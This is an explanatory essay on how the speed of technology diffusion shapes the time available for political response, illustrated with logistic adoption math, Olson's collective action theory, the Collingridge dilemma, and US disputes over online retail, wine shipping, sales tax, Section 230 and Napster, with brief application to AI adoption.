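# How the speed at which technologies spread affects the time politics has to respond

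## How technologies spread and how affected groups organise

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new technology among the people or firms that could use it. Economists usually measure it as the share of these potential users who have adopted the technology by a given date, and many study it to explain why some countries grew rich before others. Diffusion also matters politically because new technologies tend to hurt somebody, most often the firms and workers already in the trade (the incumbents), and sometimes neighbours, customers or the public at large. Those people need time to notice what is happening, find each other and get a rule adopted. Meanwhile, the technology keeps spreading, and its users become a constituency that would object to losing it.

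The speed at which a technology spreads affects the window for political response, meaning the period between when its effects become visible and when restricting it becomes impractical or impossible. Online shopping began in the mid-1990s and drew customers away from shops over more than twenty years. This gave shopkeepers, and the American states that were losing sales tax, time to go to the courts and to Congress repeatedly. Taxi drivers had a much shorter window. Ride-hailing, in which a phone app matches passengers with drivers in their own cars, began in 2010 and reached hundreds of cities within about five years, often before a city had decided whether the service was legal. It is unclear whether the extra time helped the shopkeepers, so speed may not decide who wins. The same uncertainty applies to artificial intelligence, where safety rules are at stake as well as jobs.

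### The diffusion curve

The share of people using a new technology usually traces an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, start the history of the idea with Zvi Griliches, an economist who in 1957 studied how hybrid corn seed spread across the American Midwest. One explanation for the shape is that people learn from users they know, so each new user recruits others until few non-users remain. Another is that potential users differ, and those with the most to gain go first. In its simplest form the curve is logistic:

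share = 1 / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here t is the date in years, t0 is the date at which half of the potential users have adopted, and the rate r, per year, sets how steep the curve is. The ratio of users to non-users, called the odds, grows by the same factor, e^r, every year.

Suppose that a legislature needs three years to pass a law and starts on the day 1% of people use the technology, when there is one user for every 99 non-users. With r = 0.3, the odds grow about 2.5-fold in three years, and roughly 2% of people use the technology when the law passes. With r = 1.5, the odds grow 90-fold and the share is about 48%, so nearly half the population has a stake in the law by the time it passes.

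In this calculation, speed and delay matter only as a product, r multiplied by the years of delay. A law that takes three years when r = 1.5 faces the same share as one that takes fifteen years when r = 0.3. A slow technology therefore gives its opponents no advantage if the legislature's delay is proportionally longer. Halving the delay in the fast case, from three years to eighteen months, lowers the share on the day of the law from 48% to about 9%.

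Of the two rates, r = 0.3 is ordinary for a digital technology, and r = 1.5 is faster than any included in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries* (2026). Greene, Gidden and colleagues fitted logistic curves to national records for more than a hundred technologies, excluding fits with a rate above 1 as possibly implausible. The median rate was 0.16, which means 27.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the eventual level. Digital technologies had a median of 0.26. Rates have risen over time, from a median of 0.10 for technologies first sold in 1743 to 0.61 for those first sold in 2011. These records are national, but a new service can spread through one city much faster than through a country, and taxi rules are mostly set by cities. The last three columns below apply the formula to each rate.

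| Rate r per year | Where the rate comes from | Years from 10% to 90% | Years from 1% to 10% | Share when the three-year law arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Median in Greene and colleagues | 27.5 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 0.26 | Their median for digital technologies | 17 | 9 | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | Slow case in the example | 15 | 8 | 2.4% |
| 0.61 | Their median for technologies first sold in 2011 | 7 | 4 | 6% |
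| 1.0 | The fastest fit they kept | 4.4 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 1.5 | Fast case in the example | 3 | 1.6 | 48% |

AI use at work seems to be spreading at an intermediate rate. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, reported that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier. If everyone is a potential user, that rise implies a growth rate of about 0.5 a year, at which use would take about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Two survey points are weak evidence for a curve, but the rate is at least well below 1.5.

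The logistic curve counts adopters but does not measure how much each of them uses the technology. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic path once the measure includes intensity of use. Slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for *AI as Normal Technology* put the share of American adults using generative AI at about 40%, but the share of working hours they spent using it at between 0.5% and 3.5%. Intensity of use may matter more for politics than the number of users, since a person who has tried a service twice is unlikely to write to a councillor to save it.

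### Three speeds

When people say a technology is "moving fast", they may mean that its capability is improving quickly, that firms are releasing products quickly, or that the public is adopting those products quickly. With ride-hailing, the capability barely changed, because people already had phones that could track their location, but firms expanded quickly from city to city and the public quickly adopted the service. With AI, all three are changing at once, and people often cite evidence about one as evidence about another.

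Narayanan describes four successive stages and a way to measure each. Benchmarks measure capability, studies of how much a tool improves people's work measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the last stage, in which organisations restructure around the technology. Each stage also has its own causes of delay. A model that can pass the bar exam may still be too unreliable for a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions. Once a product is reliable, firms may still take years to reorganise, and laws and norms may take years to change.

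*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the view that the later stages may not stay slow. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. On this view, much more capable systems might also solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job, in which case curves fitted to tractors and telephones would be a poor guide. Which view is right depends on whether the delay comes mainly from limits of the tool, which a better tool would fix, or mainly from the organisations and laws around it.

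The distinction matters because different harms depend on different speeds. A worker loses a job to AI only after an employer has adopted it, so the time available to make a rule about jobs depends on how fast employers adopt AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to wait for it to spread. One person with access is enough. For that kind of harm, the window may close around the day of release, when the adoption share is close to zero, and the worked example above would greatly overstate the time available. Someone could consistently believe that legislatures have a decade to deal with AI's effects on employment but only months to deal with a dangerous model.

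### Why some losers organise and others do not

Having time to respond helps a group only if its members can act together. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why many groups with a shared interest never act on it. Each member benefits from a new rule whether or not they helped win it, so each does better by leaving the work to others. Economists call this the collective action problem.

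The size of a group strongly affects whether it organises. Suppose a licensing rule would be worth $10 million a year to a trade, and the campaign for it costs $1 million. If the trade consists of five taxi fleets, each stands to gain $2 million a year, and any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. If it consists of 20,000 small shops, each gains $500, and no shop will pay. Suppose the rule also costs a million passengers $15 each a year. Together they lose $15 million, more than the trade gains, but hardly any of them would hire a lobbyist over $15.

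Concentrated losers therefore tend to beat scattered ones, even when the scattered ones lose more in total. Large groups do sometimes organise, which Olson explained by their offering members something outsiders cannot get, such as insurance, or compelling people to join. A union or trade association that grew in these ways is already organised when a new technology arrives. The people least likely to organise are those who do not know they belong to the group, such as an applicant whom a firm would have hired had it not bought software instead.

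Users of the new technology are also scattered, so on Olson's account they should be politically weak. But the firm that brings the technology into the trade is a single actor with much to gain, and it may be able to organise its customers, as Uber did through its app.

### Comin and Hobijn's test

If concentrated incumbents can fight a new technology, their resistance should affect how fast it spreads. Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, looked for this effect in data on 20 technologies in 23 countries between 1788 and 2001. Nobody kept records of lobbying over such a long period, so they had to infer it.

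They argue that makers of an old technology can hold off a new one by lobbying only if the new one is a modest improvement, because customers will switch to a vastly better one despite any barriers. The old producers also need a legislature that takes little lobbying to put up barriers and has little fear of judges or voters. Institutions that make barriers easy to obtain should therefore slow technologies that have a close older rival and have little effect on the rest, a prediction that few other explanations share.

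Comin and Hobijn used technical histories to judge whether each technology had a real rival. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they classed it as having none. The telephone saved less than two-thirds of the time the telegraph took on the tasks they compared, so they counted the telegraph as its rival. Railway freight has a rival only in countries with canals. In a second classification, they also considered whether making the old technology needed large fixed costs, which keep the number of producers small. In their model, producers in a crowded and competitive trade earn too little surplus to buy a legislator. This supports Olson's conclusion by a different argument, since his shopkeepers have the money but no reason to contribute it.

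They then compared countries on four measures: the effectiveness of the courts, the degree of democracy, military rule, and how freely the legislature can act. As predicted, effective courts and democracy sped up the spread of technologies with a close rival more than that of other technologies, while military rule and a freer legislature slowed it more. They estimate that the effect amounts to about half of the variation in how far technologies with a close rival had spread. Comin and Hobijn (2009) kept the conclusion in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

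Railways in nineteenth-century China may show how groups that stand to lose from a technology can slow its spread. Railways threatened the income of junk owners and of officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute by canal. Opponents blew up bridges, and railway builders could not get permits or got them only for bad ground. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometres of track, while Spain, about a nineteenth of its size, had thirteen times as much. Spain was not a democracy for much of that period, but it had no navigable rivers and so no canal interests to oppose railways. Belgium had both canals and a fairly democratic government, and it built railways quickly.

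The test has weaknesses. It never observes lobbying, all 23 countries are rich today, and the sorting of technologies rests on judgement, though Comin and Hobijn checked that doubtful cases such as radio and television did not account for the result. When they gave each country separate baselines for technologies with and without a rival, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and lost statistical significance in the simpler of the two sortings. The effect of a legislature with a free hand persisted.

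Two later works fit the pattern but add little proof. Greene and colleagues expected technologies that replace an older one to spread faster than others, but found that they spread more slowly, at a median rate of 0.13 against 0.22. Lobbying could explain this, but so could people being in no hurry to replace something adequate they already own. The Mercatus Center's *Do Governments Impede Transportation Innovation?*, a summary of a study by the economist Robert Krol, applies nearly the same model to taxi firms' resistance to Uber. Mercatus, a free-market think tank, treats the barriers as a loss to consumers, though a taxi driver might see them as the political system working as it should.

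Comin and Hobijn asked whether politics slows technology, so their data do not show whether fast technology weakens politics. In their results, democracy appears to help new technologies because voters punish legislators who sell protection to incumbents. That is a reason to doubt that more democracy means more say for displaced workers.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it is hard to regulate a technology at the right time. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time the need is plain, the technology is part of so many routines that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge thought the problem could be avoided, and argued for forms of control that adapt as evidence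 comes in.

The pacing problem is the claim that law changes more slowly than technology, so that the gap between them keeps growing. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) credits the idea to Marchant and colleagues (2011) and Moses (2007). Writers often conflate it with Collingridge's dilemma, but *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, separates the two. The distinction is worth keeping because a parliament could have either problem without the other. If it could legislate overnight, it would have no pacing problem but would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what to forbid. If it had perfect foresight but took three years to pass a law, it would have only the pacing problem.

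In the worked example, the pacing problem is the three years the law takes to arrive, and Collingridge's dilemma determines when those years begin. The example generously assumed that they begin at 1% adoption. If the harm becomes visible only when 5% of people use the technology, the law arrives at about 11% adoption in the slow case and at 83% in the fast one.

Politicians sometimes start responding to a technology before it causes harm. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and found parties already arguing over AI and work while its effects on employment were still uncertain. This is earlier than in the usual theory of labour politics, in which parties respond after workers have lost out. Even in 2026, though, fewer than one speech in a hundred touched on the subject, and discussing it in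 parliament is only an early step towards making rules.

Critics of the pacing problem object that it treats each new technology as if no existing law applied to it. Laws on fraud, negligence, employment and unfair competition do not list the devices they cover, so they apply to a new device from its first day. Gaps remain where an older law assumed a human being would be present. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on the global governance of AI, gives two examples: maritime law long defined a ship as "manned", and traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended. A legislature can close such gaps with a short amendment.

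The objection is fairly strong for ride-hailing. Cities already had taxi laws, often strict ones, and the dispute was over whether those laws covered a phone app and whether anyone would enforce them. The objection is weaker where the technology causes a new kind of harm, or where general law provides only for damages after an irreversible injury. It also affects how to date the first binding rule, meaning a law, regulation, court order or enforceable contract, not a voluntary promise. A judge who applies a forty-year-old statute to a new service produces a binding rule that a count of new statutes would miss.

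### Four predictions, and a warning about cause and effect

The simplest prediction is that more time helps the people who lose from a technology to organise. Associations need years to recruit members and raise money, and lawsuits need years to reach a high court. If time is what matters, opponents of technologies that spread slowly should get more of what they want than opponents of those that spread quickly.

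The outcome may depend on how many people already use a technology when it is first regulated, rather than on time itself, because legislators hesitate to take away something that half their voters use. If so, a technology that spreads quickly should still be easy to restrict if it is regulated early, while one that spreads slowly but goes unregulated for twenty years should be as hard to restrict as ride-hailing was. Web commerce and ride-hailing would then have more in common than their speeds suggest.

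A prediction closer to Olson, and to Comin and Hobijn, is that speed hardly matters. It holds that the result depends on whether the losers were already organised and had a veto point, a place in the legal or political process, such as a permit or a court order, where someone can stop a project. Taxi owners with a licensing board and a lawyer on retainer can act within weeks, while twenty thousand shop owners with no connection to one another may fail to act in twenty years.

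The last prediction, that a sudden shock may be easier to organise against than slow erosion, contradicts the simplest one. A shock gives many people a large grievance at once, whereas a shop that loses 2% of its trade every year may never lose enough in one year to make fighting worthwhile. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), a model of how quickly an economy should adopt AI, holds the total number of displaced workers fixed and shortens the climb from 10% to 90% adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4. The same number of workers lose their jobs, but at the peak they lose them more than three times as fast. Whether faster losses lead workers to organise or only increase demand for retraining is an empirical question.

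Distinguishing between these accounts requires the same five facts about every case: how fast the technology spread, when opponents first organised, when the first binding rule came, how widely people used the technology by then, and who got what they wanted. More than one account can be partly right. For instance, a veto point may be what allows a rule to come before people start using the technology.

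The comparison can also mislead, because speed is partly a result of politics. Greene and colleagues note that regulations, tariffs and bans can slow a technology and that subsidies can speed it up. Organised opposition could slow AI in the same way, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Railways spread slowly in China largely because their opponents did well early, but someone who knew only that the railways spread slowly and the opponents did well might conclude that slow spread had given the opponents time.

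A partial remedy is to measure how fast a technology spreads only until the first binding rule, and to compare places that regulated the same technology differently. But a firm that expects a ban in one city may launch in another first, and then expected political opposition affects even the early part of the adoption curve, without any public fight.

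## Commerce on the web: two decades of disputes, 1995 to 2018

Americans went online quickly but were slow to shop there. In 1995, 42% of American adults said they had never heard of the internet, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet & Tech*. Five years later, about half of American adults were using it, according to surveys in Pew Research Center's *Internet use*. Online shopping did not reach a tenth of retail sales until the end of 2018.

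The table gives both measures year by year. The number of users comes from *Internet users for the United States*, published by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The online share of sales is for the last quarter of each year and comes from FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales*, except for the 1998 figure, which covers the whole year and comes from ITIF's *E-Commerce Leapt From 10.5 Percent of Retail Sales to 14.6 Percent* (2022).

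| Year | Internet users per 100 people | Online share of retail sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 9.2 | – |
| 1996 | 16.4 | – |
| 1997 | 21.6 | – |
| 1998 | 30.1 | 0.2% |
| 1999 | 35.8 | 0.6% |
| 2000 | 43.1 | 1.0% |
| 2001 | 49.1 | 1.2% |
| 2002 | 58.8 | 1.5% |
| 2003 | 61.7 | 1.9% |
| 2004 | 64.8 | 2.2% |
| 2005 | 68.0 | 2.6% |
| 2006 | 68.9 | 3.1% |
| 2007 | 75.0 | 3.5% |
| 2008 | 74.0 | 3.6% |
| 2009 | 71.0 | 4.1% |
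| 2010 | 71.7 | 4.6% |
| 2011 | 69.7 | 5.1% |
| 2012 | 74.7 | 5.6% |
| 2013 | 71.4 | 6.1% |
| 2014 | 73.0 | 6.6% |
| 2015 | 74.6 | 7.4% |
| 2016 | 85.5 | 8.2% |
| 2017 | 87.3 | 9.1% |
| 2018 | 88.5 | 9.9% |

Internet use spread faster than most technologies. If everyone is a potential user, the rise from 1995 to 2000 implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.4 a year, compared with the median of 0.26 that Greene and colleagues found for digital technologies. The apparent stall between 2007 and 2015 is probably due to changes in survey method, since Pew recorded a fairly steady rise from 74% to 86% over those years.

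For online shopping, the rise from 1999 to 2018 implies a rate of only about 0.15, close to Greene and colleagues' median for technologies of every kind. Assuming that online sales will level off at a quarter of all retail sales raises the rate only to 0.17. The online share grew roughly linearly, by about half a percentage point a year, according to ITIF. Total retail sales were growing too, so an average shop could lose market share to online sellers every year without its own sales falling. Then the pandemic pushed the online share from 11.9% to 16.3% in a single quarter of 2020, roughly nine years' growth at the old pace. The share fell back afterwards, but it was 17.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026).

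Trades varied widely around these averages. Music and air tickets moved online within a few years, while groceries hardly moved for two decades. Businesses were ahead of households. The U.S. Census Bureau found that American wholesalers already took 5.3% of their sales electronically in 1999, much of it over private networks older than the web. The shift online was therefore slow for retail as a whole, but much faster for travel agents and record companies.

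### Atkinson's study of the middlemen

The web threatened middlemen by letting producers sell directly to customers. In January 2001 Robert Atkinson published *The Revenge of the Disintermediated*, a study of how middlemen were keeping web sellers out. Atkinson worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank allied with centrist Democrats, and later founded ITIF. Atkinson (2002) summarised the findings in testimony to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law.

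In Maine, optometrists lobbied for a ban on giving patients their own prescriptions, which would have stopped patients from ordering contact lenses online. Colorado pharmacies wanted to make it illegal for drug plans to charge patients less for medicines bought by mail or online. Seventeen states required mortgage brokers to keep an office in the state and hire residents. eWeek's *Big Backlash* (2001) reported that auctioneers in New Hampshire, North Carolina and Tennessee were pressing officials to make eBay sellers pay auctioneers' registration fees.

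Some of the pressure came from private companies. Atkinson cited a survey of 50 consumer-goods manufacturers in which two-thirds named conflict with their retailers as the biggest issue in selling online. Levi Strauss closed its web shop in 1999, mainly because retailers that stocked its jeans objected.

Atkinson estimated that all this cost American consumers at least $15 billion a year. That is about $53 a person, the kind of loss Olson thought nobody would organise over. Reason's *Consumers, Wake Up! Middlemen Are Ripping You Off*, a column about the study, likewise complained that consumers would have more clout than the middlemen if they organised, but most had no idea what was happening.

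The estimate deserves some caution. The institute wanted e-commerce to grow and treated the restrictions as protectionism, and the FTC repeated the $15 billion figure only as a private estimate. Atkinson also told eWeek that obstruction by middlemen had caused about a tenth of e-commerce failures, which is hard to check because so many web companies ran out of money in that period. The middlemen had public reasons for their rules, such as keeping alcohol from minors and preventing eye damage. Atkinson considered many of these reasons a smokescreen, but a rule can protect both the public and a trade.

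Some of the victories the study describes did not last. In 2003 Congress required all optometrists to give patients their contact lens prescriptions, a rule Atkinson had urged the FTC to adopt.

### Car dealers and wine wholesalers

Car dealers did better than optometrists. They already had state franchise laws, which govern contracts between carmakers and independent dealers and in most states forbid carmakers to sell new cars themselves. Texas applied its law to a Ford website that sold used cars returned at the end of their leases. A buyer chose a car online, Ford delivered it to a dealer for a test drive, and the dealer earned a commission. Dealers still complained, and a state official ruled that Ford was acting as a dealer. Ford closed the site, and in November 2000 an administrative law judge ordered it to pay $1.7 million. According to eWeek, a federal court upheld the ban.

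The dealers therefore had a binding rule in their favour before many people bought cars online, and they kept adding to it. The Mercatus Center examined three aspects of the relationship between carmakers and dealers, and found that fewer than half of the states regulated all three in 1979. By 2014 all but one did. Atkinson counted 49 states that banned direct sales, while a Justice Department paper cited in ITIF's *Comments to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division Regarding Anticompetitive Regulations* (2025) found 45. Tesla, which had no dealers of its own to protect, won exemptions in several states in the 2010s, but as of 2025 direct sales were still illegal or tightly restricted in most of the country.

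Wine wholesalers started from a similar position. After Prohibition ended in 1933, most states adopted a three-tier system, in which wineries sell to licensed wholesalers, wholesalers sell to shops, and shops sell to drinkers. A winery that ships wine directly to a customer bypasses both the wholesaler and the shop. The FTC's *Possible Anticompetitive Barriers to E-Commerce* (2003), a staff report on wine, found that 26 states barred most direct shipments from other states, and that seven of those states treated such shipments as a felony. States that allowed shipping often made it inconvenient. Montana charged customers $50 for a "connoisseur's permit", and Minnesota let people order wine from other states but not over the internet.

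The wholesalers also got early help from Washington. In 2000, when direct shipments of all kinds made up about 3% of spending on wine, Congress gave state attorneys general the power to sue out-of-state shippers in federal court.

To measure how the bans affected buyers, the FTC's staff compared wine sold online with wine in shops around McLean, Virginia. Of a sample of wines available online, 15% were not sold in any shop within ten miles. Buyers who chose the cheapest delivery could save an average of 8% to 13% on bottles costing more than $20, and about 20% on those above $40. Cheap wine could cost more online because of postage. The staff's comparison is firmer evidence than Atkinson's total, though it comes from one suburb. The staff also asked states that allowed shipping about sales to minors, and most reported few or no problems.

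The number of small wineries had grown while wholesalers were merging. Between 1984 and 2002 the number of licensed wholesalers fell from 1,600 to 600, and many of them would not carry wines made in small quantities. Wineries and their customers brought at least seven federal lawsuits. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Michigan and New York could not let in-state wineries ship to customers while barring out-of-state wineries from doing the same. States could still ban all wineries from shipping to customers, or require alcohol to pass through the three tiers of producer, wholesaler and retailer.

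Most states chose to allow wineries to ship directly to consumers. Free the Grapes!, a group that campaigns for direct shipping, says in *20 years of direct shipping* (2025) that wineries could legally reach less than 51% of American adults before the ruling. By the start of 2026, only Utah and Delaware still had a complete ban, according to the group's *Direct-to-Consumer Wine Shipping Laws in 2026* (2026). Delaware's ban ended that August, according to 6abc's *Direct-to-door wine shipments to become legal in Delaware* (2026).

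The wholesalers kept more than that list suggests. *Granholm* concerned wineries, but a wine shop with thousands of labels is arguably a bigger threat to wholesalers. The National Association of Wine Retailers' *Retailer Shippng White Paper* (2025) counts only 12 states, plus the District of Columbia, that let out-of-state shops ship to customers. Distillers face similar opposition. During the pandemic, California began letting small distilleries ship bottles to customers. Sabalow (2026), in *California craft liquor delivery is about to go away*, reported that wholesalers, the Teamsters union and the state's wine industry had lobbied against making this permanent. Wineries had fought the wholesalers over shipping for years, but now joined them to keep a competitor out.

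### Travel agents and newspapers

Travel agents fought through their national association to keep their airline commissions, but they lost. For years airlines had paid them about 10% of the price of each ticket. In February 1995, when fewer than one American in ten was online, Delta capped the commission on domestic flights, and other large airlines followed. The agents sued under antitrust law and won a settlement of more than $80 million, but they didn't get the old commissions back. The airlines made more cuts as customers learned to book for themselves, and by 2002 the big airlines had stopped paying standard commissions.

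When five airlines set up the booking site Orbitz, travel agents also lobbied Congress and the administration to shut it down, arguing that it broke antitrust law. Orbitz opened in 2001, and the Justice Department closed its investigation two years later without taking action. Congress created a panel in 2000 to look into the agents' troubles, but it reported in November 2002, after airlines had stopped paying agents commissions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and fewer than 80,000 by the middle of the next decade.

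Travel agents had no law they could enforce against the airlines. Car dealers could turn to state legislatures, but the federal Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes or services. Travel agents also had no limited supply of licences to defend, as taxi companies later had against Uber. Their opponents were a handful of airlines, which were more concentrated than the agencies and had wanted to cut distribution costs before the web made it easy.

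Their fate was unusual, as History News Network's *Meet the New Middleman, Same as the Old Middleman* points out. Estate agents, who also sold information that the web gave away, still charged an average of about 5% of a house's price. They had some control over the listings. eWeek reported that the National Association of Realtors required brokerages to list exclusively with its own website. Controlling something that a new competitor needs may protect an incumbent as well as a law does.

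Newspapers had more time than travel agents to respond politically, but did less with it. American papers earned about $19.6 billion from classified advertisements in 2000, according to their trade association. That year Craigslist, which let people post most notices free, began expanding from San Francisco to other cities. Specialised sites for jobs, cars and homes also competed for advertisements. Yet the papers' classified income was still around $17 billion in 2005, after a dip and a partial recovery. By 2010 it was below $6 billion. The recession of 2008 caused part of this fall, so it is hard to say how much was due to the web, and it must have been harder to tell at the time.

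A publisher looking at the 2005 figures could reasonably have concluded that the worst was over. The harm became unmistakable only when the business had mostly gone, which is Collingridge's problem. It's also unclear what publishers could have asked for in 2000, since few people would have supported a law against free advertisements for second-hand goods.

The laws that publishers did win made different companies pay. Australia's competition authority began an inquiry into digital platforms in 2017, and in February 2021 parliament passed a bargaining code aimed at Google and Facebook. The government could designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate payments with news publishers. If the talks failed, an arbitrator would choose between the two sides' final offers. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week before the government softened the bill. The government never designated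 a platform, but the threat of designation led to deals worth about A$200 million a year. In 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals.

Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so publishers got no money from it and lost the readers those sites had sent them. Neither company could have made a threat like removing news in 2001, when Facebook did not exist and Google was a small search engine. By 2023, newspapers had been losing advertisements for twenty years, and for much of that time the firms they would have to bargain with had been growing stronger.

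### The sales-tax dispute, from Quill to Wayfair

Shops and state governments had a more definite grievance, which was that shops had to add sales tax to their prices while distant sellers often did not. The Supreme Court confirmed this arrangement in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992). North Dakota wanted Quill, which sold office supplies by catalogue, to collect tax from its roughly 3,000 customers in the state. The justices ruled that a state could demand this only of a seller with a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. Customers still owed the tax, but hardly any of them paid it. Fewer than 2% of Americans used the internet at the time, so few people were thinking about online shopping, but the rule applied to it automatically.

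The Court added that Congress could change the rule by passing a law, but Congress did not do so for 26 years. Meanwhile, states tried to weaken the argument that sellers could not cope with thousands of local tax rates. They began to simplify their rules together in 2000, and an agreement between them took effect in 2005. In 2008 New York avoided the limits of *Quill* by treating website owners in the state who earned commission on links to Amazon as part of Amazon's presence there. Amazon sued and lost in the state courts. One large state therefore already had a binding rule that applied to the largest seller when online sales were 3.6% of the total.

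Small shops had trouble organizing, as Olson's theory of collective action would predict, but Walmart and Target had a great deal at stake and backed a national campaign in the name of Main Street. In 2013 the Senate voted 69 to 27 to let states require distant sellers to collect sales tax. Amazon supported the bill, since it was building warehouses in more and more states and would soon have to charge the tax anyway. eBay, whose sellers were mostly small, opposed it. The House never voted on the bill, and many of its members were wary of anything that looked like a new tax.

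The states eventually won in court. In 2015 Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had voted with the majority in *Quill*, wrote that the Court should reconsider it. South Dakota, which has no income tax and relies heavily on sales tax, passed a law in 2016 that deliberately broke the *Quill* rule to create a test case. Sellers had to collect the tax if they sold more than $100,000 of goods into the state in a year or made 200 separate sales there. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (June 2018), the Court upheld this approach by five votes to four, in an opinion written by Kennedy. By then online sales were 9.6% of retail sales.

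Because online shopping spread slowly, the states still had something to gain from winning the dispute after 26 years, but the delay cost them revenue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, estimated that states could have collected between $8 billion and $13 billion more in 2017 if they had been able to tax all distant sellers. The 2018 ruling had the least effect on Amazon, the company shopkeepers feared most, because it had been charging sales tax on its own goods since spring 2017 in every state that had one. The ruling did not bring shopkeepers' customers back either, as the online share of retail sales has risen by more than seven percentage points since.

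### Rules made while few people were online

Congress moved quickly to protect web companies from liability for their users' posts. In May 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message that a user had posted, because it moderated its message boards. After the ruling, a service that removed some posts seemed to face more legal risk than one that removed none. Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, proposed a remedy within weeks, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 that August. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996. Under Section 230 a website is not, for most legal purposes, the publisher of what its users post, even if it moderates those posts.

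About one American in eight was online when Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. The people it would later disadvantage, such as victims of anonymous defamation, could not have organised against it because most did not yet know they would be victims. Newspapers were better placed to see the danger but had little reason to care about a law on message boards. In 2008 a federal appeals court relied on Section 230 to reject a claim that Craigslist was responsible for discriminatory housing advertisements, although a newspaper could have been liable for printing the same ones. The law had given websites an advantage over newspapers in classified advertising, where competition between them had barely begun in 1996.

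Cox and Wyden also sponsored the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, when online sales were 0.2% of retail. For three years, it prohibited new taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce. States could still apply their ordinary sales taxes to online sellers with a shop or warehouse in the state. Untaxed online shopping, which people sometimes blame on the act, resulted from *Quill*. Congress extended the moratorium repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

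These two laws fit the prediction that a rule is easiest to make while a technology has few users, but they favored the new companies. Legislators of both parties wanted the industry to grow and had heard from hardly anyone it might hurt. To reverse the laws, a later majority would have had to take benefits away from companies that most voters used every day. Congress first narrowed Section 230 substantially in 2018, and only for sites that assist sex trafficking.

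### Napster

Napster, released in June 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers for free, and it spread faster than anything else on the early web. In February 2001 the research firm Media Metrix counted 26.4 million users. The music industry had to respond in much less than twenty years, and it was able to.

Five companies sold most of the world's recorded music, and they already had a trade association with lawyers. They sued Napster in December 1999, six months after it launched. They needed no new law, because copying a song without permission already infringed copyright. The question was whether Napster was responsible for what its users did. A judge ordered Napster to stop in July 2000. An appeals court suspended that order, then largely agreed with the judge in February 2001. The judge issued a revised injunction in March, and Napster shut down its network in July 2001.

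The program's users were a large constituency, and many were angry, but a judge does not need their votes. The program's design also made the order easy to enforce. Users passed songs directly to each other, but they found them through a central index kept by the company, and the service was useless without it.

The record companies' victory did not end the copying, because successors such as Kazaa worked without a central index that could be shut down. The industry sued thousands of individual users and won a Supreme Court case against file-sharing companies in 2005, but American revenue from recorded music fell by about half between 1999 and 2014. The lawsuits did preserve the record companies' rights over their recordings, so Apple, and later Spotify, had to license them. It took two years to stop one firm and more than a decade to find a legal business that customers preferred to free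 copying.

### What the extra years were worth

The same five facts are available, at least roughly, for most of these disputes.

| Who wanted the rule | First organised | First binding rule | Use at that point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers | Before the web | State franchise laws, before the web | None | Kept most bans on direct sales |
| Wine wholesalers | Before the web | State laws after 1933 | None | Lost most bans on wineries, kept most on shops |
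| Travel agents | Before the web | None that restored commissions | – | Lost |
| Newspapers seeking payment | Mainly in the 2010s | Australia, 2021 | Nearly universal | Some payments, some since withdrawn |
| States and shops seeking sales tax | Before the web, against catalogues | New York, 2008; nationally, 2018 | 3.6% of retail sales; 9.6% | Won the tax, not the customers |
| Web companies seeking immunity | 1995 | Section 230, 1996 | About 13 people in 100 | Won |
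| Web companies opposing new taxes | By 1998 | Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | 30 people in 100 | Won |
| Record companies | Before the web | Injunction, 2001 | About 26 million users | Closed Napster, not file sharing |

Newspapers and small shops had more time to respond than record companies but did worse, which suggests that time was not what mattered most. The groups that stopped a web seller quickly had a law in force before the web arrived and enough money to enforce it. Travel agents were organised but had no such law. They went to court almost at once when their commissions were cut, and they still lost their income. Their case casts some doubt on the idea that a sudden shock helps, since a shock may get people to organise even when they have no forum in which they can win.

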